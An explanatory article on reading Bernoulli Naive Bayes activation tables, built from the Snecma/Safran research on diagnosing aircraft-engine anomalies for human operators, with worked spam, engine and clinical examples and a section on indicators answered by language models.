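# Reading a Naive Bayes classifier's decisions from binary indicators

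## Naive Bayes, binary indicators and the operator who decides

A Naive Bayes classifier is a statistical method for sorting cases into classes. It stores how often each feature occurs in each class of past examples, then multiplies those frequencies to find the class that best fits a new case. Its most familiar use is filtering e-mail spam. If every feature is the answer to a yes/no question, nearly everything the classifier takes from its training data fits into one table, with a row for each question and a column for each class. In 2014, engineers at the French engine maker Snecma (now Safran Aircraft Engines) and statisticians at Université Paris 1 proposed showing this table to the people who decide whether an aircraft engine needs maintenance.

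### From the flight to the recommendation

Sensors in a jet engine record quantities such as the exhaust gas temperature and the speed of the high-pressure core. Satellite messages carry a selection of the readings to the ground, where algorithms search the series, flight after flight, for changes that could be early signs of a fault. An alarm does not go straight to the airline. As Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2014), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Indicators Aggregation*, describe the process, a human operator first confirms or rejects each suspected anomaly. The operator then looks for its probable origin, which allows an estimate of the repair cost and of the time the engine will be out of use, and sends a recommendation to the company that owns the engine. (The word "operator" always means this person on the ground, never the airline.)

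Missed faults and false alarms both cost money. If the operator misses an early sign, the engine may shut down in flight, or the crew may have to abort a take-off or turn back. At best, the airline delays or cancels a departure. If the operator confirms an anomaly in a healthy engine, the airline may carry out an inspection that finds nothing, or even remove the engine from the aircraft. Removal is serious when replacements are scarce, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes severe shortages of serviceable engines and longer than normal waits for repairs.

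The reliability of the engines makes the balance harder to strike. *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) gives a 2013 rate of 0.005 aborted take-offs per 1,000 departures, or one in 200,000, for the CFM56-7B, which Snecma built with GE. When serious problems are that rare, a detector sensitive enough to catch them will also go off for many healthy engines, and the operator has to deal with the false alarms.

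Experts usually specialize in one part of the engine and design algorithms for that part, but the diagnosis has to cover the whole engine. At Snecma, the operator combined the algorithms' results rather than simply checking one alarm at a time. Two algorithms may give conflicting results, or a result may have very low confidence. Some faults show up only as a mismatch between two subsystems, each of which seems perfectly normal on its own.

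*Engine Health Management in Safran Aircraft Engines* (Bastard, Lacaille and colleagues, 2016) describes a newer monitoring system in which the company's support center still confirms each alert before the airline receives it. The paper sets targets of less than 5 percent of messages unrelated to a real event and at least 80 percent of events detected, and it cites Rabenoro's work among the tools that should help the support staff decide. GE Aerospace puts the number of commercial engines that it and Safran monitor at about 38,000. CFM (2024), the two companies' joint venture, reported a 45 percent increase in detection rates and credited both its software and its support team. The figure does not separate the software's contribution from the team's, but the shared credit suggests that people were still part of the process ten years after the proposal.

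### Classes, indicators and their probabilities

A classifier is a rule, usually a computer program, that assigns each case to one class from a fixed list. For a spam filter, the cases are messages and the classes are "spam" and "legitimate". In the engine experiments, each case is a short series of measurements of a signal, and there are four classes: no change, a change in variance, a change in mean, and a change in trend.

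An indicator is a feature with two values, 1 (on) or 0 (off), that records the answer to one yes/no question about a case. For an email, one indicator might record whether the message contains the word "prize", and another whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. For an engine, an indicator might record whether a particular statistical test finds a jump in the level of a signal.

The activation probability of an indicator is the probability that it is on, given that the case belongs to a particular class. Suppose someone has sorted 1,000 messages by hand into 400 spam and 600 legitimate ones. The word "prize" occurs in 120 of the spam messages and 6 of the legitimate ones. The indicator for "prize" therefore has an activation probability of 120/400 = 0.30 for spam and 6/600 = 0.01 for legitimate mail. These probabilities need not add up to one, because each describes a different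 set of messages. The activation table lists such probabilities, with one row per indicator and one column per class.

The prior of a class is its probability before the indicators are known, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. In this mailbox the prior of spam is 400/1,000 = 0.4. Of the 126 messages that contain "prize", 120 are spam, so the posterior of spam given only that word is about 0.95. This is easy to confuse with the activation probability of 0.30, which is the probability that a spam message contains "prize".

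Conditional independence is the assumption that, once the class is known, one indicator's value gives no information about another's. In a primary school, pupils with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Among children of the same age, shoe size is of almost no use for predicting who reads well, so the two features are nearly independent once age, which plays the role of the class, is known. By contrast, a spam message that contains "prize" is more likely than other spam to contain "winner" too, so these two indicators remain dependent even when the class is known.

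Naive Bayes assumes that all the indicators are independent of one another given the class, whether or not they are, which is why it is called naive. Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2015), in *Search Strategies for Binary Feature Selection for a Naive Bayes Classifier*, call this assumption "unrealistic" and add that their engine indicators are highly redundant by construction. They use the method anyway because it is simple and robust and a domain expert can follow it.

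### The formula for yes/no indicators

The version of Naive Bayes that takes binary indicators is called Bernoulli Naive Bayes, after the Bernoulli trial, a single trial with two outcomes. In *Text Classification using Naive Bayes*, Shimodaira (2020) compares each class to a set of weighted coins, one per indicator, that are all tossed to produce a case. Classifying a case means inferring from the results which class's coins were tossed.

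Let $x_j$ be the observed value of indicator $j$, either 1 or 0. Let $p_{jk}$ be the activation probability of that indicator in class $k$, and $\pi_k$ the prior of the class. With $m$ indicators, the posterior of class $k$ is

$$P(k \mid x_1,\dots,x_m)=\frac{\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big[x_j\,p_{jk}+(1-x_j)(1-p_{jk})\big]}{\sum_{c}\pi_c\prod_{j=1}^{m}\big[x_j\,p_{jc}+(1-x_j)(1-p_{jc})\big]}$$

One term in the square bracket is always zero, so the factor is $p_{jk}$ if the indicator is on and $1-p_{jk}$, the probability of finding it off in that class, if it is off. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the indicators are conditionally independent given the class. The denominator adds up the same product over all the classes, which makes the posteriors sum to one. It is identical for every class, so comparing the numerators is enough to find the most probable class.

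Back to the mailbox, now with the second indicator. Say the sender is in the address book for 20 of the 400 spam messages (0.05) and for 420 of the 600 legitimate ones (0.70). A new message contains "prize" and comes from a stranger, so the first indicator is on and the second is off:

- spam: 0.4 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.114
- legitimate: 0.6 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.0018

The posterior of spam is 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.0018), or about 0.98. It was 0.95 with the word alone, so the sender's absence from the address book raised it. If the same message had come from a known sender, the two products would have been 0.006 and 0.0042, and the posterior would have dropped to 0.59.

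People tend to forget the factor for an indicator that is off, partly because a rival version of the method does without it. The Stanford NLP Group's *The Bernoulli model*, a textbook chapter from 2008, sets the two side by side. The multinomial version counts how many times each word occurs, and words that do not occur leave its decision untouched. The Bernoulli version ignores repetition and treats absence as evidence. (It pays for this with long documents: a single mention of China may be enough for it to file an entire book under "China".)

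Absent indicators alone can even determine the classification. Shimodaira's worked example has a training set of eleven documents, six on sports and five on informatics, and eight indicators for words such as "goal", "tutor" and "variance". For a document containing none of the eight words, the formula gives informatics a posterior of about 0.87, although sports has the higher prior. The sports documents contain four of the words on average and the informatics documents fewer than three, so a document with none of them looks more like informatics. Likewise, when all of an engine's indicators are off, the classifier assigns it to "no change" because the factors $1-p$ are close to one for that class and much smaller for some of the anomalies.

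Estimating the numbers takes nothing beyond counting. If $N$ is the number of training cases, $N_k$ the number in class $k$, and $n_{jk}$ the number of those in which indicator $j$ is on, then

$$\hat p_{jk}=\frac{n_{jk}}{N_k},\qquad \hat\pi_k=\frac{N_k}{N}.$$

A person with the training set could check any cell of the table by hand. Each estimate is a single proportion that does not depend on which other indicators are in use, and a few hundred examples per class are enough to estimate it quite well. Rabenoro and colleagues give this as the reason their classifier did almost exactly as well on new signals as on the ones it had learned from.

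If an indicator was never on in a class, plain counting estimates its probability as zero, which makes the whole product for that class zero whenever the indicator is on. The usual remedy, which the Stanford chapter follows, is to add one to the count and two to the total. A word that occurs in three out of three documents then gets 4/5 instead of 1, and a word that occurs in none out of one gets 1/3 instead of 0.

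### The gray box

The engine papers use the random forest as the benchmark for Naive Bayes, and it was the more accurate of the two in their tests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions that ends in a class. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the forest combines the trees' votes to give its answer.

Nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once, so a classifier built from them is a black box, meaning that people can see its output but cannot follow how it was reached. Rabenoro and colleagues rule out black boxes for engine monitoring. They argue that operators are trained to read indicators designed by experts and to combine these into a decision on their own. Operators would not accept an automated decision given without explanation, because it would fit neither their skills nor the industry's current standard. They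 might accept a "gray box", which the papers define as a method that is at least partly explainable by logical or probabilistic reasoning. Rossi (2015), in *Health Monitoring*, a page about the doctoral thesis behind the work, says the purpose is to let field experts accept the automated decision "(or not!)".

A second argument, from the 2014 conference paper, is that the problem seems too complex for fully automated decisions, so a person will have to judge in any case and the software should improve that judgment. The paper therefore accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for a classifier that people can interpret. Both arguments support the same design, but they are separate claims, because operators could welcome a display that doesn't improve their decisions or resist one that would.

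The experiments measure accuracy on simulated signals and do not test whether operators refuse black boxes, though two of the four authors worked in Snecma's health monitoring department and presumably knew the operators. The papers also differ on which methods count as gray boxes and which as black boxes. *A Methodology for the Diagnostic of Aircraft Engine Based on Indicators Aggregation* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) uses only random forests and lists them among the interpretable methods, in the hope that with few enough indicators an operator can look at each one and form a rough idea of how the forest could have reached its decision. In the papers that add Naive Bayes, the forest "would be unacceptable for human operators". The work on search strategies reports that domain experts accept the gray box on the condition that its indicators come from their own scores, which suggests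 that the origin of the indicators matters to them at least as much as how the classifier combines them.

Naive Bayes combines readable indicators in a way that is also readable. For instance, the operator can see that a certain indicator is on for about 1 percent of normal signals and 97 percent of signals with a shift in the mean, and can refer to these figures when the indicator comes on.

The paper sets out to give operators a "proof of decision", but it says that the activation table "does not 'explain' the decisions made by the Naive Bayes classifier" and promises only "easily interpretable hints". The narrower claim is right, because the table describes classes and is the same for every engine in the fleet. The decision for a particular engine also depends on which of its indicators are on or off and on the priors, and the table contains neither.

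## How the indicators are built and how many are kept

Experts on jet engines can usually say what kind of change would worry them, such as a lasting rise in a temperature, but seldom how long to watch for it or how large it has to be. Rabenoro and colleagues therefore turn each piece of advice into many indicators that differ only in their settings, and use labeled examples to choose which to keep. *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic* builds 810 indicators for a single signal from three statistical tests. The final classifiers use 23 of them on one data set and 11 on the other.

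### From one signal to 810 indicators

The signals are simulated. Real early signs of failure are scarce, partly because scheduled maintenance tends to remove them, and only experts can label them. Each simulated signal has between 100 and 200 readings. It represents a quantity that experts have already corrected for throttle position, outside temperature and other flight conditions, so a normal signal is only noise around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An abnormal signal changes at a random point in the middle 60 percent of the series, where the noise widens, the average jumps, or the readings start to climb. Each of the two data sets has 6,000 signals, half of them normal. The sets differ only in the size of the jumps, which range from about 1 to 5 in set A and are half that size in set B.

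For example, an invented signal has 150 readings, and its average jumps from 0 to 2 at reading 90. The program slides a window of 50 readings along the signal, one reading at a time, which gives 150 − 50 + 1 = 101 windows. In each window, it compares the first 25 readings with the last 25. The window that starts at reading 65 has the jump exactly in the middle, so its two halves differ clearly. In windows that end before reading 90 or start at or after it, both halves contain the same kind of noise and differ only by chance.

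Three tests compare the two halves of each window. The Mann-Whitney U test ranks all 50 readings and checks whether those in one half tend to rank higher, to detect a shift in level. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two halves' cumulative distribution curves, so it responds to any difference between the distributions. The F test compares the variances and assumes Gaussian noise. Each test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. A test is positive for a window when its p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance.

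The simplest indicator is on if a test is positive in at least one window. There are 27 of these, from three tests, three window lengths (30, 50 and 100 readings) and three significance levels (0.005, 0.1 and 0.5). In a normal signal with 101 windows, a test will be positive by chance in about 50 windows at the 0.5 level and about 10 at the 0.1 level. Even at the 0.005 level, it will average about one false positive for every two signals. A simple indicator at the 0.5 level is therefore on for practically every signal and carries almost no information.

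False alarms are a particular nuisance with engines that hardly ever fail, so the authors add confirmatory indicators, which require several windows to agree. There are three kinds of rule:

- The global ratio is on if the test is positive in at least 10, 30 or 50 percent of all windows.
- The consecutive ratio requires the same share of windows to be positive in one unbroken run.
- The local ratio requires 2 positive windows out of 3 consecutive ones, 3 out of 5, or 4 out of 5.

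Suppose the U test at the 0.005 level is positive in 25 windows in a row around the jump in the example, which is roughly what a jump of that size would produce. This is about a quarter of the 101 windows, so both ratio rules are on at 10 percent and off at 30 and 50 percent. The local rules are all on, at least if "consecutive" means windows that start one reading apart.

The paper also uses steps of 5 and 10 readings between windows, and the step size affects how much evidence a confirmation provides. Windows of 50 readings that start one reading apart share 49 of them, so a chance fluctuation that makes one window positive will often make its neighbor positive too. Windows that start ten readings apart share only 40, so their agreement is somewhat better evidence.

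Three rules with three settings and three steps make 27 confirmatory indicators for each of the 27 original combinations, or 729 in total. Adding the simple indicators gives 756. On the experts' recommendation, all of these are also computed on a smoothed copy of the signal, a moving average over five readings, which doubles the total to 1,512. Only 810 are distinct, because many have identical values on all 6,000 signals. For example, smoothing barely affects the test results, and at lenient levels nearly every window is positive whatever the rule.

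None of the three tests is specifically for trends, and the authors left such a test out on purpose. A climbing signal still triggers the U test because its later readings are higher than its earlier ones. But the test uses only ranks, so it can't distinguish a steep climb from a jump within the window. The simulated climbs are steep, with a mid-range slope raising the signal by about 75 over 50 readings, compared with 5 for the largest jump. Once the window has passed a jump, its two halves have similar values again, whereas during a climb the second half stays higher until the signal ends. A rule that uses several windows can therefore separate trends from jumps, even though no single test does.

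### What a 0 or a 1 leaves out

The program gives operators binary indicators instead of p-values because the authors expected operators without enough statistical training to misinterpret p-values. They considered the raw test statistics even harder to interpret. An indicator of 1 means only that the test rejected "no change" at the stated level.

This is easier to read, but the cutoff is crude. At the 0.005 level, p-values of 0.0049 and one in a billion both give a 1, while 0.0051 gives a 0. The indicator also discards the date and size of the change, which would presumably interest someone who has to recommend a repair. The authors acknowledge that the raw data generally can't be recovered from the indicators, but call this "a minor inconvenience" as long as the indicators capture all possible failure modes. A simulation with three known kinds of anomaly can't show whether that condition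 holds for real engines, and the authors leave that question to field experience and expert review.

Using several significance levels restores part of what each cut removes. In the work on search strategies, Rabenoro and colleagues give the general form. A score $s$ is any number that an expert's method computes from a signal $X$ with settings $w$, such as a p-value for a given window. For each threshold $\lambda$ there is one indicator:

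$$I_{w,\lambda}(X)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(X,w)\le\lambda\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Together, the three simple indicators for the same test and window length show which of four bands the smallest p-value falls in, from below 0.005 to above 0.5. The indicators overlap, since whenever the one for 0.005 is on, the one for 0.1 must be on too, and Naive Bayes counts the same evidence more than once.

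Choosing indicators also tunes the tests, which helps because the experts could not supply the window lengths and levels. For example, keeping the F test with windows of 100 readings at the 0.005 level sets both. An earlier study by Rabenoro and colleagues, which only separates normal from abnormal signals, lists the settings of the ten best indicators on each of two data sets. Fifteen of the 20 use the strictest level and none uses 0.5. Six of the ten indicators rely on the F test in the first data set, where the noise is Gaussian. Only two do in the second, where the noise has a skewed distribution that violates the F test's assumption, and the program made this change without anyone having to specify that the noise was different.

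Tuning can't fix problems in the signals themselves, however. The second data set also imitates imperfect correction for flight conditions by adding a slow wave to 1,200 of the 3,000 normal signals. Even with all 810 indicators, a random forest classified only 80 percent of this set's signals correctly, compared with 96 percent on the first set. The signals were also shorter and had different noise, so the wave is not the only possible cause. But a slow wave does change a signal's level, so an indicator that detects the change is working as defined.

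### Cut-offs learned from the data

In the engine work, people choose a short list of thresholds before looking at the data. A program can also try every possible threshold and keep the one that best separates the classes. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to turn medical measurements into binary indicators, then classifies them with the same Bernoulli version of Naive Bayes.

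One of their data sets has eight measurements for each of 768 people, some with diabetes and some without. For glucose, the program takes each value that occurs in the training data as a candidate cut-off and sorts the patients into a table with four cells: above or below the cut-off, with or without diabetes. It then computes the chi-square statistic,

$$\chi^2=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(O-E)^2}{E},$$

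where $O$ is the number of patients in a cell and $E$ the number to expect there if glucose and diabetes were unrelated. The cut-off with the largest statistic, and so the smallest p-value, becomes the threshold. Because the program picks the smallest of many p-values, the winning one overstates the evidence that the measurement matters at all. Garcia and colleagues treat it as no more than a practical guide to where to cut.

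To find out how stable the thresholds are, they repeated the search on 1,000 random resamples of the data. These are the results for five of the eight measurements:

| Measurement | Cut-off | 95% interval | Diabetes at or below cut-off | Diabetes above cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 127 | 112 to 159 | 19% | 62% |
| Body mass index | 29.8 | 26.2 to 31.2 | 16% | 46% |
| Age (years) | 28 | 24 to 31 | 19% | 49% |
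| Pregnancies | 6 | 2 to 7 | 29% | 56% |
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 68 | 60 to 96 | 25% | 40% |

The last two columns are posteriors (probabilities of the class given the indicator), not activation probabilities. A glucose value of 140 turns the indicator on at the published cut-off, but another sample of patients could easily have produced a cut-off that leaves it off. The interval for blood pressure is even wider relative to its cut-off.

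How much this matters depends on how the cut-off is used. Garcia and colleagues compared the chi-square rule with nine others, including cutting at the median, and found none significantly better on any of their three data sets. On the diabetes data, all ten ranked patients by risk about equally well. The classifier as a whole can evidently tolerate different cut-offs. The exact value matters more to a clinician who reads "glucose above 127" as a medical boundary, because nothing in the indicator shows that 115 or 150 might have worked nearly as well.

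The paper gives 23 millimeters as the cut-off for skin thickness in its summary of the diabetes data but 31 in a worked calculation for one patient, and doesn't explain the difference. That patient's value is 24, so the indicator is off in the calculation but would be on with the lower cut-off. Turning it on would only raise the posterior for diabetes, which is already 0.97, so this patient's classification would stay the same, but that of a patient near the borderline might change.

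The significance levels in the engine work have the advantage of meaning the same thing in every data set. If the test's assumptions hold, a level of 0.005 means that the test gives a false positive in 0.5% of windows of pure noise. A learned cut-off is in familiar units such as milligrams or years, but its exact value is estimated from one sample.

### When a language model answers the questions

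A statistical test needs a series of numbers, but many cases come as text, such as a patient's description of symptoms, a complaint or an email. A language model can supply the indicators for these cases by answering yes/no questions about the text. Because the questions are in plain English, the resulting table is even easier to read than the one for engines, though the reasons for the model's answers may be unclear.

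*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) describes an "agentic classification tree", a decision tree (not a Naive Bayes classifier) in which a language model writes the questions and answers them. To distinguish tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis, the program starts with a generic question and revises it by looking at the cases it sorts wrongly. After two revisions, the question is whether the text shows evidence of coughing up blood. Most of the symptoms in the finished trees also appear in lists from the World Health Organization and other medical sources, which is good evidence that the questions are sensible, although the model can still answer them incorrectly.

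With the same method and data, accuracy on the tuberculosis task ranged from 68 percent with the weakest of four language models to 82 percent with the best. Each model wrote its own questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether the errors came from bad questions or bad answers. All four were small models, and current ones would probably do better. But the paper warns that a tree of this kind may still suffer from hallucinations and inconsistent answers. One wrong answer can permanently send a case down the wrong branch of a tree, while in Naive Bayes it corrupts one factor of a product, and the other factors may outweigh it.

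Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, use a design closer to the activation table. A language model writes ten yes/no features and answers them for every case. A logistic regression then gives each feature a weight and classifies each case by adding the weights up. After each round, the program shows the language model how often each feature was on in each class, as an activation table does, so that it can replace features that do not separate the classes. When the task was sorting online comments by emotion, the language model dropped "presence of exclamation marks" because the feature was on for several emotions alike.

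On a credit-risk task, accuracy was 69 percent with the revised features, 65 percent with the first draft, and 51 percent when the language model judged the applicants directly. Each test used only about 100 cases, so the difference between the first two figures is uncertain. A credit officer can check a feature such as "Number of satisfactory trades below 15" against the applicant's report, and ordinary code could evaluate it without a language model. One of the features for emotions, "rhetorical question structure without interrogative intent", is understandable, but two careful people might disagree on whether a comment has it. Butler and colleagues point out that every wrong answer about a feature goes into the classifier's training data, and recommend measuring the accuracy of these answers separately from that of the final classification.

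A little arithmetic shows how much is at stake. *GenZ* (2025), a statistical model whose features also come from a language model, assigns each feature its own probability of error. The same idea works for an activation table. If an indicator is truly on with probability $p$ in some class, and the language model gets a fraction $e$ of the answers wrong in either direction, it will answer "yes" with probability

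$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e.$$

When an indicator is truly on in 97 percent of one class and 1 percent of another, seeing it on favors the first class by 97 to 1. If one answer in ten is wrong, the observed rates become 87.6 and 10.8 percent, and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1.

Naive Bayes copes well with the language model's errors because it estimates its probabilities from that model's answers. It learns 0.876 and 0.108, and gives the indicator less weight accordingly. But someone reading the table can take the 0.108 in the row labeled "coughs up blood" to mean that one in nine patients of that class does so, when the true rate is one in a hundred. The figure is how often a particular language model answers "yes", and it may go out of date as soon as someone replaces that model. A U test, by contrast, always gives the same result on the same readings, and anyone with the readings can check it.

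### Ranking the indicators

No operator could review 810 values for every alarm, so the engine papers need a way to choose among them. Their first method is mRMR, short for "minimum redundancy, maximum relevance", which builds up a list one indicator at a time. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is zero for independent variables and at most 1 bit when one of them is a yes/no indicator. If $S$ is the set of indicators already on the list, the next one is the indicator $X_j$ with the highest value of

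$$I(X_j;Y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}I(X_j;X_i),$$

where $Y$ is the class. The first term rewards an indicator for what it reveals about the class, and the second penalizes it for overlapping with those already chosen.

Suppose the first indicator chosen is a U test indicator. A near-duplicate of it provides 0.58 bits of information about the class but shares 0.50 bits with the first choice, so its value is 0.08. An F test indicator provides only 0.30 bits about the class but shares 0.05 bits with the first choice, so its value is 0.25. The F test indicator is therefore chosen next, although it is much less informative about the class on its own.

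To choose how many of the ranked indicators to keep, Rabenoro and colleagues train a Naive Bayes classifier on the first indicator, then on the first two, and so on, up to 30. They keep the number that gives the highest accuracy on the 1,000 training signals, which is 23 for set A and 11 for set B.

Dropping the other indicators also improved accuracy. With all 810, Naive Bayes classified 77.2 percent of the test signals correctly on set A and 73.8 percent on set B. With only the selected indicators, it reached 89.1 and 88.1 percent, not far below the random forest. The redundant indicators had evidently lowered accuracy, because Naive Bayes counts the same evidence again for each near-copy.

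With all 810 indicators, the classifier's most common error was labeling normal signals as "change in variance". It did this for 667 of the 2,500 normal signals in the set A test data. These make up 59 percent of its errors, although the paper describes the errors as not concentrated on one class. Such an error would send an operator to investigate a healthy engine.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. *Anomaly Detection Based on Aggregation of Indicators* (Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014), a short conference paper, reports an experiment that appears to use the same data, since the random forest figures are identical to four decimal places. But it puts Naive Bayes with all 810 indicators at 86.9 percent on set A and 86.3 percent on set B. If those figures are right, selection gained only about two percentage points, instead of 12 on set A and 14 on set B. The longer paper does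 not explain the change. Either way, the classifiers with 23 and 11 indicators did at least as well as the one with 810, which is enough to justify the short list.

The order of the ranking is also questionable. On set A, the error for jumps and trends fell sharply when the 23rd indicator was added. This indicator is on for 67 percent of trends but only 0.3 percent of jumps, and no other indicator in the selection separates the two nearly as well. It belongs to the "3 out of 5 consecutive windows" family. The paper doesn't give its window length and step, but short windows ten readings apart would produce this pattern. A jump affects at most two such windows strongly enough to make them positive, while a trend keeps producing positive windows until the signal ends.

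The most useful indicator for one of the four classes ranked last, and a cap of 20 would have excluded it. The authors suspected that the ranking was not optimal and suggested a search that uses the classifier directly.

### Searching with the classifier itself

mRMR is a filter: it ranks indicators by their statistics, without asking how well any classifier would do with them. A wrapper search tries out sets of indicators on the classifier that will eventually use them. A forward search starts from nothing and adds the best remaining indicator at each step, and a backward search starts from all of them and removes the worst. A floating search alternates between the two until neither helps.

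Wrapper searches are usually slow, since every candidate set means training a new model. Naive Bayes avoids most of that work because it treats each indicator separately. The logarithm of the numerator in its formula is a sum,

$$\log \pi_k+\sum_{j}\log P(x_j\mid k),$$

so adding or removing an indicator means adding or subtracting one term. For $N$ signals and $P$ indicators, a complete forward or backward search takes on the order of $NP^2$ operations, the same as a full mRMR ranking. A classifier that has to start afresh each time would need about $NP^3$. With some 800 indicators, that is roughly 800 times as many.

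A second difficulty is how to score the candidates. Many of the indicators leave the number of misclassified signals exactly as it was, so the search has no reason to prefer one to another. Rabenoro and colleagues therefore also try a finer score, the average probability that the classifier gives to the wrong classes:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\hat P(y_i\mid x_i)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of signal $i$ and $x_i$ its indicator values. An indicator that makes a correct decision more confident improves this score even if it changes no decision.

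They compared ten combinations of search and score on new simulated signals with 814 indicators. Seven of the results, in order of the number of indicators kept, are:

| Search | Score | Indicators kept | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR ranking | misclassified signals | 19 | 14.35% |
| Backward | misclassified signals | 27 | 13.08% |
| Backward | average error probability | 86 | 12.83% |
| Forward, then backward | misclassified signals | 92 | 12.38% |
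| Backward, then forward | average error probability | 122 | 11.68% |
| Forward | average error probability | 207 | 12.25% |
| Ranking by relevance alone | misclassified signals | 422 | 13.87% |

These errors cannot be compared with the accuracies on sets A and B, because the new signals have different anomalies. In particular, the trends now rise by only 1 to 5 in total, so they are much closer in size to the jumps. Differences of a few tenths of a point within the table mean little, because with 6,000 test signals each figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

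The method in the last row ranks indicators by relevance alone, with no penalty for redundancy. It keeps 422 indicators, many of them near-copies of each other, and performs worse than the backward search, which keeps 27.

The gains from a longer list shrink quickly. Going from 19 indicators to 27 corrects about 76 of the 6,000 test signals, or nine to ten per extra indicator. Going from 27 to 122 corrects about 84 more, or less than one per extra indicator. The authors recommend the method that keeps 122 because it has the lowest error. But they also say that analyzing decisions indicator by indicator is realistic only if the number of indicators "remains relatively small", and 122 is about four times the limit of 30 in the earlier work. When decisions have to be explained to an operator, the backward search with 27 indicators looks like the better choice.

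### How many can a person read?

Rabenoro and colleagues set the limit of 30 to avoid "flooding the human operator", but they did not test lists of different lengths on operators to see where understanding breaks down. Other researchers chose different numbers, also without such tests. Butler and colleagues use ten features throughout. Grari and colleagues limit the depth of their trees, so that a typical tuberculosis decision takes about three questions. Garcia and colleagues keep all the measurements in each data set, eight for diabetes and 30 for breast cancer. They show that someone with a printed table and a calculator can reproduce a diabetes prediction, but say they have not tested whether clinicians find the tables useful.

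The number of rows in the table is only a rough guide to the effort of reading it. Of the 23 indicators for set A, 14 are versions of the U test, seven of the F test and two of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. An operator might read the 14 U-test indicators together as a check for a change in level, which would take little more time than reading one. But they are not interchangeable, as the 23rd indicator shows, and they are hard to tell apart in the printed table because it leaves out the window lengths, steps and significance levels. As a result, four rows have the same label.

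The bigger problem is that all these numbers refer to a single simulated signal, while a real engine has many sensors and the operator has to judge it as a whole. If each of ten monitored quantities needed only a dozen indicators, the list would have 120 entries. A fixed limit for the whole engine would mean choosing between indicators from different subsystems, and the selection might drop the only one that responds to a rare fault. The paper lists signals with several variables among its topics for future work.

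## Reading the table of activation probabilities

For each of the 23 indicators selected on set A, Rabenoro and colleagues print four activation probabilities, one per class. Five of the rows are enough to show how the table works:

| Indicator | No change | Variance | Mean | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confu(2,3) | 0.0103 | 0.011 | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| F test | 0.0207 | 0.830 | 0.742 | 0.779 |
| conff(3,5) | 0.0523 | 0.721 | 0.540 | 0.121 |
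| KS test | 0.0160 | 0.294 | 0.972 | 0.936 |
| confu(3,5) | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.673 |

In the table's labels, "conf" stands for confirmation by neighboring windows, the next letter gives the test (u for the U test, f for the F test), and the numbers give how many windows must be positive and out of how many. For example, confu(2,3) is on if the U test is positive in at least two out of three consecutive windows. "F test" and "KS test" (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) are simple indicators, which need only one positive window.

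The table omits the significance level, the window length and the step, which a full description would also include. Rabenoro and colleagues gave them in their earlier study of normal and abnormal signals, where confu(2,3) uses the 0.005 level and windows of 50 readings that start five readings apart. The omission matters most for the last row, because it shares the name confu(3,5) with three other rows, each of which is on for 90 to 99 percent of both jumps and trends.

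### Along a row and down a column

Each row shows which classes an indicator can distinguish. Confu(2,3) is on for about 1 percent of normal signals and of variance shifts, but for 97.1 percent of jumps and 93.9 percent of trends. If it is on, the level of the signal has almost certainly moved, but this does little to distinguish a jump from a trend because their probabilities are nearly the same.

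An entry means little until it is compared with the others in its row. Dividing one entry by another gives the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the weight of evidence. When confu(2,3) is on, the ratio is 0.971/0.0103, or about 94 to 1, in favor of a jump over no change, but only 1.03 to 1 in favor of a jump over a trend. When an indicator is off, the ratios use 1 minus each entry. For confu(2,3), this gives 0.9897/0.029, or about 34 to 1, in favor of no change over a jump.

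The second row shows that the F test, which compares variances, is on for 83 percent of variance shifts but also for 74 percent of jumps and 78 percent of trends, although the noise in those signals never gets any wider. This happens because of the sliding window. Suppose the signal jumps from 0 to 3 in the middle of the window's first half. Half the readings in that half are then around 0 and the rest around 3, so its variance is about 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, compared with 1 in the other half. The F test is therefore correct to detect a difference in variance, even though the noise is unchanged. An operator who takes the indicator to mean that the noise has increased will often be wrong, because it shows only that something has changed.

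Each column describes a typical signal of one class. For example, variance shifts usually turn on the indicators that use the F test but not those that use the U test. The sum of a column is the average number of indicators that are on for that class, whether or not the indicators are independent. Over all 23 rows, the sums are 0.5 for no change, 6.1 for variance, 19.0 for mean and 18.5 for trend. A signal with no change therefore usually turns on no indicators, and counting the active indicators would be enough to distinguish it from most mean shifts. The count would not help distinguish a mean shift from a trend.

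### One decision, multiplied out

Suppose the classifier has only the first two indicators, and a signal leaves confu(2,3) off and turns the F test on. The priors are the classes' shares of the simulated data, one half for no change and one sixth for each anomaly. Because confu(2,3) is off, its factor in the formula is 1 minus its table entry.

| Class | Prior | confu(2,3) off | F test on | Product | Posterior |
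|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1/2 | 1 − 0.0103 = 0.9897 | 0.0207 | 0.01024 | 6.5% |
| Variance | 1/6 | 1 − 0.011 = 0.989 | 0.830 | 0.13681 | 86.3% |
| Mean | 1/6 | 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 | 0.742 | 0.00359 | 2.3% |
| Trend | 1/6 | 1 − 0.939 = 0.061 | 0.779 | 0.00792 | 5.0% |

The four products add up to 0.15856, and dividing each by this sum gives the posteriors. The classifier decides on a variance shift.

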